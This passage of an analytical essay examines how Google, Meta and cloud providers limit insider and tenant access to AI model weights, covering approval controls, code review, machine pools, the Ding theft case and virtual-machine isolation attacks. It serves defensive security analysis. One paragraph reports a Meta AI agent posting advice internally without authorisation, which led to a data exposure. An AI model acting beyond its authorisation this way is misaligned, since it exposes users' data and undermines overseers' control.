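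A mistake in a common design affects every site that uses it. The parent company also has to design for all its users, who may care more about cost and speed than about resisting a state's best spies. Common ownership lets the parent company design for the lab's needs, but the lab still has to persuade it to do so.

### The people and parts that remain

Google and Meta, like Amazon, still need people to replace failed chips, update firmware and restart servers. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the kinds of privileged access in a data center: host, hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), storage, network, physical and support.

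Suppose 50 people at a lab can reach the weights, and the lab rents from a provider where 500 people can reach the machines. If the provider buys the lab and changes nothing else, the number of organisations falls from two to one, but the number of people stays at 550. If Habryka's estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 people is even roughly right for Anthropic, merging with its providers would still leave it far above the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted. The parent could later reduce the number by withdrawing people's access, but a provider could also do that for a tenant.

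The trusted computing base does not shrink either, because the same firmware, operating systems and scheduler still have to work correctly. The lab must also still trust its chip suppliers. Google is one of Meta's suppliers, so Meta must trust a rival even on its own campuses.

### Executives with authority over the weights

Common ownership may also create a danger that renting avoids. The executive in Habryka's scenario is an outsider who needs accomplices for a crime against another company, which can sue, call the police and move its business elsewhere. If the executive's own company owns the model, he can ask for a copy openly, and the technician he asks may have no reason to think the request improper. Taking the weights for private gain or for a foreign government would still be illegal, but the executive could present the theft as ordinary business.

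The usual safeguard, approval by a second person, is also weaker when the lab and the operator are part of the same company, because the person asking and the person approving may both answer to the same chief executive. When a lab rents its infrastructure, its own employee can refuse a request from the provider's management without risking his job.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, developers restrict the ability of all their staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on using their models. This is advice to the industry, not a firm commitment by Anthropic. At an independent lab, the highest person restricted would be the lab's own chief executive, but at Google DeepMind the restrictions would also have to cover executives at Google and Alphabet, whom a lab renting Google's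 chips would treat as outsiders.

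## How does Google limit what its own staff can do?

Google tries to set up its systems so that almost no employee can reach anything sensitive alone. It calls access "unilateral" if one person can use it without approval from another authorised person. A Google paper on its production services (the live programs behind its products and infrastructure) describes how the company has removed most such access. These limits are meant to stop employees who misuse their access and outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. Google also counts contractors, business partners and former employees as insider risks if they have or had authorised access. Anthropic's policies leave open whether another company's staff can count as insiders.

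Most of the published detail is two or three years old. The production paper describes the system as of June 2024 and still carried that date in June 2026. Google says that its policies may change and that some services need extra time to adopt its newest controls. The paper is therefore better evidence of what Google can do than of what protects any particular system today, including those that hold Gemini's weights.

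### Checking each machine as it starts

Google's defence against altered firmware begins with its Titan security chip. The chip is a hardware root of trust, meaning that the machine's other checks depend on it. As a server starts, it records a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, a process called measured boot. Each server also has its own identity, which Google can tie to the root of trust and to the software the server started.

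A server needs credentials to communicate on Google's production network. *Building core strength* (Farag and Plybon, 2023) lists "credential sealing" as a step in Google's boot process. This locks the credentials so that a machine can open them only if it has started with the expected software. Google's automated systems remove or repair machines that fail the check, and Google can revoke a machine's identity centrally after a security incident.

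Suppose an administrator uses a server's baseboard management controller to install firmware that copies whatever is in memory. If the checks cover that firmware, its fingerprint won't match the next time the server starts, and the server can't join the network that a training job needs. The checks wouldn't help if somebody hid the same code in Google's official firmware, because the fingerprint would match. Google still has to trust the people who write and approve its firmware, but it has much less need to trust everyone who could install it.

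### Temporary access and a second person's approval

A program on Borg runs under a "production role", an identity that owns data. Members of the role can read, change or delete that data and run programs with the role's authority. If membership were permanent, any engineer on the team, or anyone who stole that engineer's login, could copy everything the service stores at any time. Google cannot remove everyone from the role, because its site reliability engineers need access to repair services when they break.

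Google restricts these roles with a set of controls called No Persons, or NoPe. One of them, access on demand, makes engineers eligible for a role without making them members. An engineer who needs the role asks for temporary membership, gives a business reason and waits for another authorised person's approval, which Google calls multi-party authorization. The membership typically lasts less than a day, and Google monitors what the engineer does with it. For sufficiently sensitive services, the request must also refer to an ongoing production emergency.

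Google would prefer engineers not to need membership, so it gives them safe proxies, which are programs that carry out a fixed set of commands on an engineer's behalf. A proxy immediately runs harmless commands, such as listing how much computing power a service is using, but it needs a second person's approval to shut down a service or to read or delete its data. A thief who steals one engineer's account can therefore do little through the proxy without involving someone else.

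The rules are strictest for what Google calls foundational services, such as the system that manages identities and permissions. Even emergency access to these needs approval, and a security team audits every grant afterwards. Google says it also runs Borg, its scheduler, at the highest level of these controls. This helps protect model weights because the scheduler would be a very useful target for a thief.

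NoPe greatly reduces the number of people who can act alone, but its proxies and approval software add to the trusted computing base. Google must also rely on approvers to read the requests. An approver who is busy or trusts the colleague asking may agree to almost any request, and Google gives no figures in the paper for how often approvers refuse.

### Removing the command line

Engineers traditionally repaired servers through a shell, a command line that lets them run any program on the machine. With a shell, an intruder can steal credentials, change a running program or leave something behind to use later. Google once administered its machines this way, using a remote-login tool called SSH.

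Google first monitored all SSH use centrally, recording commands and feeding them into systems that look for malicious behaviour. It found this insufficient because detection comes after the fact and a skilled intruder can disguise what they are doing. It then removed most staff's shell access to production machines. Teams that had used the shell for a few predictable tasks got narrow software interfaces for those tasks. Teams with less predictable needs send their commands to a proxy, run by a security team, that can require a second person to approve each one. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still open a shell, but only if someone else approves. Developers keep shell access to test machines that run no production services.

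Google makes one exception to its ban on unilateral access by letting a single person open a shell in a "lockout", when staff cannot get into the systems by the normal route. Without such an exception, a company could not get in to fix a failed approval system. Google creates the SSH keys for this access through a separate, auditable process, keeps them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and records everything done in the session.

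The lockout keys are Google's version of the "break glass" access that RAND's experts described. A full transcript would help Google find out what someone had copied but would not stop the copying, so the safeguard depends mostly on who can get to the hardware that holds the keys. Google does not say in the paper how many people can.

### Programs built from reviewed code

An engineer who cannot read a service's data might change the service to send him the data. Binary Authorization for Borg, or BAB, is meant to prevent this. When someone deploys a program, BAB checks that Google's systems built it from source code in a trusted repository and that another engineer reviewed the code. The job's configuration, which sets out what to run and with which permissions, needs review too. Google can also trace a running service back to its source code, which helps investigators if a malicious change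 gets through.

BAB relies on reviewers just as multi-party authorization relies on approvers. A reviewer can easily spot a line that copies a database to an outside address, but may miss a subtle bug that someone planted. Google says that most of its production workloads run under BAB, so some do not.

### Technicians within arm's reach

Technicians need physical access to the machines, and login rules don't stop someone from physically tampering with them. Google has a separate set of controls for what it calls the physical-to-logical space, which extends from arm's length of a machine to the software running on it. When designing these controls, Google considers attackers who are already allowed on the data center floor.

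Google removes or disables exposed ports and locks the remaining ones in firmware, so that a passer-by can't plug in a USB stick carrying malware. It encrypts stored data and monitors drives for tampering. In some places it also keeps the racks in locked enclosures. Farag and Plybon wrote in 2023 that only people with a valid reason could open these enclosures, and only for a limited time. This rule is missing from the summary of Google's May 2024 paper on physical controls, but the June 2024 production paper still mentions task-based access, so the rule was probably still in force.

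Software on a machine's baseboard management controller or in its operating system also sends an alert when someone tries to log in, inserts a device or opens an enclosure. Google combines these alerts to identify high-risk events, such as a rack door alarm together with an opened server case. Its systems can then shut down sensitive programs, wipe their data, cut the rack off from the network and move the work to other machines. This response suits training fairly well because a run can restart from its last checkpoint, but a false alarm could leave thousands of chips idle for a while.

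The response works only if a sensor detects the attacker, so Google's conclusion that even an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data" is too strong. An attacker who had taken over the management controller might suppress its alerts, though Google's firmware checks make such a takeover harder. Google installs the locked enclosures only "in certain scenarios" and does not say whether its TPU racks have them.

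### An engineer who wants to read a file

Suppose a Google engineer wants to copy a file that belongs to a production service with the full set of controls. She needs a company-managed device and a physical security key to log in, so a thief with only her password couldn't do so. Once logged in, she still can't open the file, because only members of the service's production role can read it, and she is eligible to join but isn't a member. She can check how much memory the service is using through the safe proxy, but the proxy holds her command to read data until a second person approves it.

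She could request temporary membership of the role. For a sensitive service, she would have to name a current emergency, and her approver could check whether it existed. If her request was approved, she could read the file, but Google would have a record of her request, her approver and her actions.

Going around the approval system is harder. She has no shell on the machine where the service runs. She could write a change that makes the service copy the file, but BAB would block its deployment until a colleague had reviewed the code. If she got into the data center and pulled out the drive, the data on it would be encrypted, and she might have set off an alarm.

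The best remaining option for an engineer who wants to steal the file is probably to deceive or recruit a colleague. Two engineers working together can approve each other's requests if both have the authority. They would leave a record, but that would deter an employee who plans to flee less than one who wants to keep her job. The engineer could also look for a service whose owners have not yet adopted all the controls.

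An independent lab that rents Google's machines benefits from many of the same restrictions, because Google uses them throughout its production environment. The lab may also get an additional one, because Google Cloud customers can require Google's support staff and engineers to get the customer's explicit approval before accessing its data, and can see logs of such access. Google has not said publicly whether Google DeepMind approves access to its data in the same way.

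### Which programs may share a machine

An attacker who can't get into a sensitive service directly may try to break out of a less protected program on the same machine. Borg usually separates programs with operating system boundaries, which are weaker than virtual machines, so a flaw in the system's core, the kernel, may be enough to let the attacker reach the service.

Google uses workload security rings to limit what its staff can do. The system sorts programs into four classes and divides machines into three types of pool. An intruder in one pool has no route to another. Borg, Google's cluster manager, follows fixed rules about which class may run in which pool.

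| Ring | Programs in it | Machines they may use |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Services critical to the security of all Google's products, such as identity management | Foundational only |
| Sensitive | Programs that could cause widespread outages or that handle sensitive product data, such as users' data | Production only |
| Hardened | Less critical programs that run under BAB or inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do | Production or development, preferably production |
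| Unhardened | Everything else, including untrusted code | Development only |

Google lets hardened programs run in two pools to save money, since strict separation would leave many machines partly idle and hardened programs can use the spare capacity. The risk is that a hardened program may share a development machine with untrusted code, which might take it over. Google therefore forbids hardened programs to start new jobs, so an intruder who captures one cannot use it to launch something on a production machine.

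Demand changes, so Google also moves machines between pools. *Workload Security Rings* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2023) recommends reviewing the balance between pools weekly. Before a machine moves, Google empties it, restarts it and runs its most thorough cleaning process, which checks that the firmware is authentic. Otherwise, an intruder could leave malicious code on a development machine and wait for a sensitive program to arrive.

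Google can also suspend these rules. Czapiński and Wolafka, who work on the system at Google, write that a sudden surge in load may leave one pool without enough machines. Reliability and security engineers may then temporarily lift the restrictions to prevent or shorten an outage, even though this makes it easier for an intruder to move between rings. An attacker who could cause an outage might therefore be able to get the restrictions lifted. Google said in 2024 that other programs never run on foundational machines, but it is unclear whether engineers could override that rule in an emergency.

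### A researcher who launches an experiment

A researcher fine-tuning a model, which means training an existing model a little further, might change her code more than ten times in a day. Under BAB, a colleague would have to review each version before she could run it. The Gmail team can accept that delay, but for her the review may take longer than the experiment.

Czapiński and Wolafka acknowledge that BAB "greatly reduces velocity" in early development and in experiments, for example when fine-tuning machine-learning models. They conclude that some workloads will always run without it, and accept that this makes it easier for an insider, or an outsider who has taken over an insider's computer, to run code they choose.

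Google described the exception more narrowly in 2024. It still said that some workloads must always run without BAB, but it referred to experiments "with no sensitive data", and its example was finding better ways to encode public data. Google did not explain why it had dropped the machine-learning example. It may have tightened the rule or only chosen a less awkward example.

If the researcher skips both BAB and sandboxing, her job is unhardened and Borg sends it to a development machine. If her code attacks the kernel, it might take over other jobs on that machine, but the rings should keep it out of the production pool.

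The rings give much less protection to the model she is fine-tuning. Her job has to load the weights, so her code can read them, and nobody else has checked what the code does with them. She could save a second copy somewhere convenient without attacking any other program. The rings are not designed to prevent this, so Google would need other controls, such as limits on where the job can write and how much data can leave the pool. It may well have them.

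A sandbox also would not stop her from misusing data that she had given the job herself. It would make her job hardened and protect the neighbouring programs, but it can reduce efficiency by double-digit percentages. Czapiński and Wolafka require BAB for sensitive workloads largely because a company needs to know that a program handling critical data works correctly, and sandboxing it only makes it unlikely to harm others.

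Much therefore depends on whether Google counts model weights as sensitive data. Its definition of the sensitive ring gives user and customer data as examples but does not mention weights. Czapiński and Wolafka call the boundary "somewhat arbitrary" and leave each organisation to draw it. Google does not publish which ring its Gemini training jobs fall into or how it classifies the weights.

The main training run for a new Gemini model would be a good candidate for BAB. It lasts for weeks and a mistake is very expensive, so the time spent reviewing its code is small by comparison. Small early experiments can probably do without BAB at little risk to the most valuable weights, because few thieves would want the models they train. Experiments on copies of a leading model, such as fine-tuning it or testing its behaviour, are the difficult cases. Many researchers may need to run them and may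 change their code constantly, and each job takes a complete set of valuable weights as input.

Google could require review for all of these experiments and accept slower research. It could also give researchers only a narrow interface of the kind RAND suggested, which would be enough for many tests but not for work that changes the weights in new ways. If it exempts the experiments from BAB, one researcher can run unreviewed code on the weights, and the rules for production services do little to prevent a theft. Common ownership does not determine which option Google chooses, because the company employs both the researchers who want to move quickly and the security engineers who want to slow them down.

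### The engineer who took Google's chip designs

Google suffered a serious insider theft in 2022 and 2023. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that helped graphics chips run efficiently in its AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models that ran on it.

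Prosecutors alleged that Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files included trade secrets on the internal design of TPUs, the systems that connect thousands of them, Google's graphics-chip systems and a custom network card. The Department of Justice's original *Indictment* (2024) specified designs for versions 4 and 6 of the TPU and for the software that assigned machine-learning work to chips.

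Google had systems that might have caught Ding earlier. It logged file transfers and compared where employees scanned their badges with where their accounts logged in. In early December 2023, it detected a new upload that Ding had made from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier uploads.

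Google discovered those uploads around December 29, after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese startup. It cut off his network access and found the uploads by searching his past activity. He had made the first of them 19 months earlier and the last of that series nearly eight months earlier. The evidence had been in Google's own records, but nobody had acted on it until the company learned of his public appearance.

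Investigators also watched video of the entrance to Ding's building and found that another employee had scanned Ding's badge on three days in December, while Ding was in China, to make it seem that he was at work. The employee said Ding had asked him to. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that prosecutors identified the helper as one of Ding's former interns. Multi-party authorization works only if colleagues refuse improper requests, and this colleague agreed to one, although scanning a badge is a much smaller favour than approving access to a sensitive service.

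A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he stole more than 2,000 pages of material and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found that the evidence merely suggested an intent to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

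On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

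The two sides disagreed about how closely Google had guarded the documents. Prosecutors alleged that Google limited access to employees whose jobs related to the subject. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents at issue. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) adds their claims that some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice and that some of the information was already public in patents. The jury still found that Ding had stolen trade secrets, which the law protects only if their owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret. A company would want a far higher standard for its model weights, and the verdict does not establish how many people had access to the documents.

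The seven categories of stolen material did not include model weights. Ding took text and designs that he could open as part of his job and paste into a note. Terabytes of weights would not fit in a note, and sending them out would create a far larger transfer for Google to notice. A thief might also have to get past the production controls, which Ding apparently never needed to do. The case is therefore poor evidence about whether those controls work, but better evidence that Google can keep good logs and still take more than a year to notice a theft. The stolen designs could also help a later attacker look for weaknesses in the machines that train Gemini.

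Ding worked on data-center software that served both Google and Google Cloud's customers, so a lab owned by Google and a lab renting Google's machines would both have had to trust him.

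## What is known about access controls inside Meta's fleet?

Google has published papers on how it restrains its own engineers. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* (Tang, 2025), a recent overview of Meta's fleet, instead explains how Meta keeps its machines cheap and helps its developers work quickly, and mentions access mostly in passing. It is still useful evidence about whom Meta's AI lab must trust, because Tang, who worked on many of the systems, describes how Meta divides up its machines, who can change the software on them, and which precautions Meta skips because it runs only its own programs on them.

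### One pool of machines

Meta once gave each major workload its own group of customised machines. According to Tang, Yu and colleagues in *Twine*, a cluster manager of the same name, which does roughly the job of Google's Borg, helped turn these groups into shared infrastructure. According to Meta (2020), the company created the shared pool in 2013, but the pool still held only 15% of the fleet in January 2019. By October 2020 it held 56%, and Meta was putting all its new computing capacity there. The company expected the pool to reach about 85% by early 2022, with the rest of the fleet in a separate pool for storage. *Evolving Cluster Management* (2024), a post from Meta's @Scale engineering conference series, puts the fleet at millions of machines in more than 20 regions, each a group of data centers within a few miles of each other.

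Clusters commonly have their own control planes, the software that decides where programs run and starts and stops them. Tang, Yu and colleagues write in the Twine paper's abstract that Meta's Twine instead uses a single control plane for a million machines. This leaves Meta with fewer control planes to secure and audit, but an intruder who took one over could start programs on far more machines. A separate control plane for the AI lab's clusters would limit that damage, but it is unclear whether the lab has one.

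### How Meta places a training job

Each team at Meta has a quota of graphics chips that it can use anywhere in the fleet. To train a model, a researcher submits a job to a global queue. MAST, Meta's scheduler for training jobs, chooses a region for the job and copies the training data there if necessary, because the chips and the data have to be in the same region.

Ordinary programs go through a similar process. One tool divides a service's needs into regional quotas, another assigns servers to each quota, and Twine places the service's containers on those servers. If containers from different services share a server, the operating system's kernel keeps their memory separate.

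This arrangement makes it harder to protect a model by securing one building. If MAST can send a job to any region with suitable chips, each of those regions must be secure enough for the most valuable job it might receive. Meta could restrict sensitive jobs to certain sites, though Tang does not mention such a rule.

The largest training runs may be an exception. Few sites have enough chips for them, so the scheduler has few places to put them. Tang also expects future AI clusters to look more like supercomputers, with very fast connections between machines, than like pools of cheap, interchangeable servers. Smaller experiments on copies of a leading model are more likely to move around. At Google, too, such experiments are the hardest jobs to fit into strict rules.

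### What Meta saves by trusting its own programs

A public cloud provider has to assume that one customer's program may attack another's. Meta owns all the programs in its fleet, so it can trust them more. The clearest example is the serverless function, a small program that a developer writes and the infrastructure runs. Public clouds run each function in its own virtual machine, while Meta runs several at once in the same Linux process, which uses the hardware more efficiently. The operating system does not separate the memory of functions inside one process, so an intruder who took control of one function might be able to read the others' data unless Meta had added some other barrier.

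Tang describes several other savings that depend on owning the programs.

| Feature | Meta's fleet | Public clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Serverless functions | Several share a process | One per virtual machine |
| Location | Meta moves programs between regions as needed | The provider cannot freely move customers' programs |
| Server types | One for all non-AI computing | Many, to suit different customers |
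| Server racks | One network switch, no second power supply | May have two of each |

Only the shared process directly weakens security. The other differences reduce cost, because Meta can rewrite its own software to survive a failed power supply but could not require a customer to do the same.

Sharing also saves time. A small team built Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, with five months of technical work, partly by reusing Instagram's code and Meta's common systems, including its platforms for training and running models. The infrastructure teams had two days' notice of the launch. The work would probably have taken longer if each team had needed permission to use another's code and systems. But this openness also lets more people affect software that the AI lab relies on.

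### If outside customers arrive

Meta has considered selling its spare computing power. If it sold that power, it could not safely let a customer's function share a process with its own functions, and it would lose much of its freedom to move work between regions. It could avoid most of these problems by setting aside whole clusters for customers and running the rest of the fleet as it does now.

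Separate clusters would not be enough if they still depended on the same management systems. An outside program that escaped its cluster and reached Twine's control plane would be inside a system that Meta designed for its own workloads. Meta could build a second control plane for customers, but it would give up some of the centralisation that makes the fleet efficient. Selling access to hosted models, which brings in no outside code, would require much less change to the design. The assumption of trust would fail only in systems that outside programs ran on or could reach.

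### Who can change the software

Meta keeps the code for all its projects in a single repository. Some companies with a shared repository let any engineer propose a change but require the project's owners to accept it. Tang writes that the vast majority of Meta's projects have no such strict rule. Engineers commit changes to the main version of the code, from which Meta builds its software. When someone updates a widely used library, the next release of every program that depends on it includes the change.

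Suppose an engineer who wants to steal a model adds a few lines to a library that the training software uses. Automated tests would probably check whether the library still worked, but they might not detect that it had also started copying files, which a human reviewer might notice. Tang says that configuration changes made by hand go through "peer code review", which suggests that ordinary code does too, but he does not describe the rule for code. Without strict ownership, the reviewer may also come from outside the team that knows the library best. Meta's open approach has exceptions, which could well include the most sensitive training software.

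Google's system for checking deployed programs also depends on reviewers, so the main difference may be speed. About 97% of Meta's services deploy new software without manual intervention, and 55% do so as soon as a change passes automated tests. More than 10,000 product developers work on the functions that handle users' requests, and Meta releases a new version of that code every three hours. A malicious change could be running before anyone checked it again. Frequent releases also help security, because Meta can fix a newly discovered flaw before many attackers have used it.

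Configuration changes travel even faster and, after review, can reach millions of running processes within seconds. Nearly every engineer who writes code at Meta also changes the settings of live systems, and Meta makes more than 100,000 of these changes a day. It also requires automated canary tests, which try a change on a small scale first. These tests are meant to prevent outages, so they may not catch a setting that gives someone access to a file.

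### What the overview leaves out

Tang's article contains much less about how Meta controls access. He explains how Meta's services find and call each other, but not how a service verifies its caller's identity. Many companies route such calls through proxies, which are a convenient place to check identity. Meta sends 99% of its calls directly between services, so it would have to put most identity checks in the services themselves or in the code library that connects them.

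The article also does not cover which employees can log in to production machines, whether they need a second person's approval, or how long their access lasts. Tang writes that Meta designs its own servers and network switches and publishes most of its hardware designs, which lets outsiders look for flaws. He does not describe how Meta checks that a server's firmware is genuine. The article is about efficiency, so these omissions are very weak evidence that Meta lacks the controls.

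The one lead on hardware security is Industry Asia Pacific's *NVIDIA Infrastructure Powers Meta’s Hyperscale AI Expansion*, which lists confidential computing among the Nvidia technologies that Meta is deploying for training and inference. The technology protects only the programs that Meta sets up to use it, so the deployment does not establish that Meta uses it to train its leading models.

### The WhatsApp lawsuit

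The most detailed allegations about staff access at Meta come from Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at its messaging service WhatsApp. Meta dismissed him in February 2025, citing poor performance. He sued that September, claiming the company had retaliated against him for reporting security failures. Frank on Fraud's blog post *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025) reproduces his complaint.

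Baig says that in 2021 he and Meta's central security team ran a red-team exercise, a simulated attack by a company's own staff. He alleges it showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could take it without being noticed or leaving a record. In 2022 he told executives that WhatsApp lacked a full inventory of its user data and the systems storing it, did not monitor who accessed the data, and had no security team on watch around the clock. He counted ten engineers working on security and said companies of a similar size needed about 200.

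Other allegations extend beyond WhatsApp's staff. In January 2024, Baig told a vice president that between 20,000 and 65,000 employees could open some tables in Meta's data warehouse, its central store of data for analysis. He says it later emerged that as many as 100,000 could open some tables. Meta had roughly 70,000 employees at the time, so the 100,000 figure can be right only if it includes contractors or unused accounts. He also wrote to Zuckerberg that the central security team had falsified reports to hide decisions not to fix weaknesses that could let someone steal data. If true, this could matter a great deal to the AI lab, because a central team presumably looks after more than WhatsApp.

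Meta disputes Baig's account. In Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), a WhatsApp vice president accused him of making "distorted claims" after losing his job for poor performance. Another spokesperson said that Baig was a junior engineering manager with several directors above him, and that the Department of Labor had dismissed his earlier complaint. Baig's lawyer gave the reporter emails in which Meta employees called him head of security. The article doesn't quote either spokesperson addressing the figure of 1,500 engineers.

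A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 but allowed Baig to try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of securities rules, or set out the elements of securities or wire fraud. His complaint is now in its fourth version. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta has asked the judge to dismiss it permanently, arguing that he repeats theories the court has rejected and still does not show that the managers responsible knew about his reports. There seems to be no public ruling yet.

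The court is deciding whether the law protected Baig's reports and whether Meta punished him for making them. It could rule either way without finding out how many engineers could open user data. The dismissal therefore does not show that his claims about access are false. They remain the account of one former employee in a dispute with the company.

Those claims concern user data, such as contact lists, profile photos and locations, between 2021 and 2024. Meta may protect model weights differently, since far fewer people need them. Meta's training jobs do use data from the warehouse, so someone who could read its tables might learn what went into a model. They could not copy the model from there, and they could not corrupt its training data without permission to write to the tables.

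### Access incidents in 2026

In March 2026, an AI agent helped cause a security exposure inside Meta. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which cites The Information, an engineer used the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted a reply on an internal forum without authorisation. Another employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours afterwards, unauthorised employees could reach systems containing sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had misused user data. It is unclear whether the company data included anything from the AI lab. One employee acting on bad advice, without malice, was apparently enough to set off the exposure. A rule requiring a second person's approval is meant to catch such mistakes as well as theft.

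An incident in June was closer to the lab's work because it involved data collected to train AI. Since April, Meta had been recording its US employees' keystrokes and screens for this purpose. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported, citing an internal security notice and three employees, that anyone inside Meta could open potentially sensitive information from the programme. Outlook Business adds that Meta's first fix failed to secure the data and that Meta then suspended the programme. Meta told WIRED it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

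The exposed material was training data, so nobody could have copied a model from it, but it could still have helped someone steal one. A recording of an engineer's screen might contain code, and a record of keystrokes might contain a password. If Meta recorded people who work with the weights, an insider could have learned from the data how to reach the weights.

Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, reports on a London case in which police arrested a former Meta employee in November 2025 on suspicion of unauthorised access to computer material. He allegedly wrote a script to get around Meta's internal checks and downloaded about 30,000 private images belonging to Facebook users. Meta says it identified the potential breach itself, fired him and referred the case to the police. If the allegation is true, Meta's controls did not stop an employee from downloading the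 images, but its monitoring did catch him.

None of these incidents is known to have exposed model weights, but they make it hard to assume that the weights are safe just because everyone around them works for Meta.

### From open weights to closed ones

The best-known leak of a Meta model is poor evidence about access controls in the company's data centers. In February 2023 Meta announced the first version of its LLaMA language model and offered the weights to outside researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, a copy was circulating publicly online. Meta's internal controls could not have protected copies it had already sent elsewhere.

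Meta then began to publish the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. A thief who stole one of these models shortly before its release would have gained only a head start. Meta still had reason to guard models it had not released, and to prevent tampering, because everyone who downloaded a corrupted model would have been exposed to it. But it had much less reason than Google to spend money on keeping finished weights secret.

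That changed with Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the new team behind it, kept the model closed. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes this as a pivot from the company's earlier open-source strategy. Meta now has to keep the weights secret for as long as they are valuable, and to protect checkpoints and experimental copies that would have mattered little once an open model was public.

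Permissions from the earlier period could be a problem. An engineer with access to stored Llama weights posed little risk after Meta published them. If Meta put Muse's weights in the same store without reviewing the permissions, that engineer could now copy a closed model. The new team may have started with separate storage and stricter rules, but Meta would need to review existing permissions as well as limit new access requests.

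A closed model's weights must also be on the servers that run it. Tang writes that Meta's software determines how many copies of a model to run for users and in which regions. If Meta handles Muse this way, each of those regions holds a complete set of weights, so securing the campus where Meta trained the model would not be enough to protect them.

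## Can technical isolation remove other users and the company's own administrators from the trusted base?

A lab can stop trusting other tenants and administrators if the machines it uses prevent them from reading anything useful, even when a tenant runs hostile code or an administrator takes a bribe. Those people then drop out of the trust footprint, but the hardware and software that block them become part of the trusted computing base. This is worthwhile if the hardware and software are easier to check than the people. Google and Amazon sell this kind of protection to cloud customers, and Google and Meta have also built it for users of their AI features.

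### How operators keep tenants apart

Operators can separate tenants in several ways. Sandboxed programs often share a kernel with other programs on the same machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an attacker has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or the processor to break out of it. A customer can also pay for a dedicated machine, and an operator can divide its fleet into separate pools, as Google does with its workload security rings.

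Even a dedicated machine may be rented to one tenant after another. In a description of its Titanium security hardware, Google (2024) considers an attacker who rents a whole machine, finds a vulnerable component and leaves something in it to attack the next tenant. Google's firmware checks should catch this when the machine restarts, if they cover that component.

None of these methods gives a tenant its own management systems. A lab with dedicated machines in a separate pool still depends on the operator's scheduler to keep other users out of the pool. It also depends on the identity service to tell its programs from an intruder's, and on the network controls to keep an intruder's machine from connecting to its own. If the operator manages the lab's encryption keys, an intruder in the key service could decrypt the lab's stored checkpoints. Google tries to limit the damage by adding regional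 information to its identity systems, so that an intruder in one place needs several credentials to spread further. In 2024 it was still extending this to more systems.

### A break-in between neighbours

In 2025, researchers in Amsterdam and Birmingham broke through the isolation between virtual machines on Google Cloud. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, describes how they rented an ordinary virtual machine and used it to read the memory of another one on the same computer. Stealing a web server's encryption key took 15 hours on average. The attack combined a processor flaw known since January 2018, which cloud providers had worked around in software, with a common pattern in the hypervisor's code that is harmless by itself.

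The team attacked only its own virtual machines, on dedicated computers and with permission from Google and Amazon. Both companies confirmed that their shared computers use the same hardware and software, but gave the team no inside information. Neither company's monitoring detected the attack. On Amazon's cloud, the technique yielded only non-sensitive data, because Amazon's hypervisor keeps customers' data out of its own memory map.

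Both companies installed a fix. Google also added a deeper defence and paid the team more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud bug programme had given. VUSec, the Amsterdam research group, wrote in its disclosure report that Google customers' data had been at direct risk. The group also credited both companies with encouraging the research and thought that providers with more secretive policies put their users at greater risk.

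The result does not transfer directly to a training cluster. Hertogh and colleagues tested general-purpose machines with older Intel processors, and Intel has fixed the flaw in the hardware of newer processors. The attacker also has to share a processor with the victim, which is impossible if a training run fills every machine it uses. Programs that support the run are more exposed. One that fetches checkpoints, for example, may run on an ordinary shared machine, and a thief who stole its keys might not need to attack the cluster.

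Newer processors have flaws too. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack called VMScape, which affects all of AMD's Zen processors, including the latest generation, according to the summary that Openwall (2025) reproduces. The part of the chip that predicts upcoming instructions doesn't distinguish between a virtual machine and its host, which lets an attacker cross the boundary between them. The flaw is in the main processor, which accelerators rely on to load their data, but an attacker would still need to run code on the same machine.

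A lab can therefore protect itself quite well from other tenants by keeping whole machines to itself, whether its parent company owns the machines or the lab rents them. Keeping out the people who run the machines is much harder.

### How a machine earns the key

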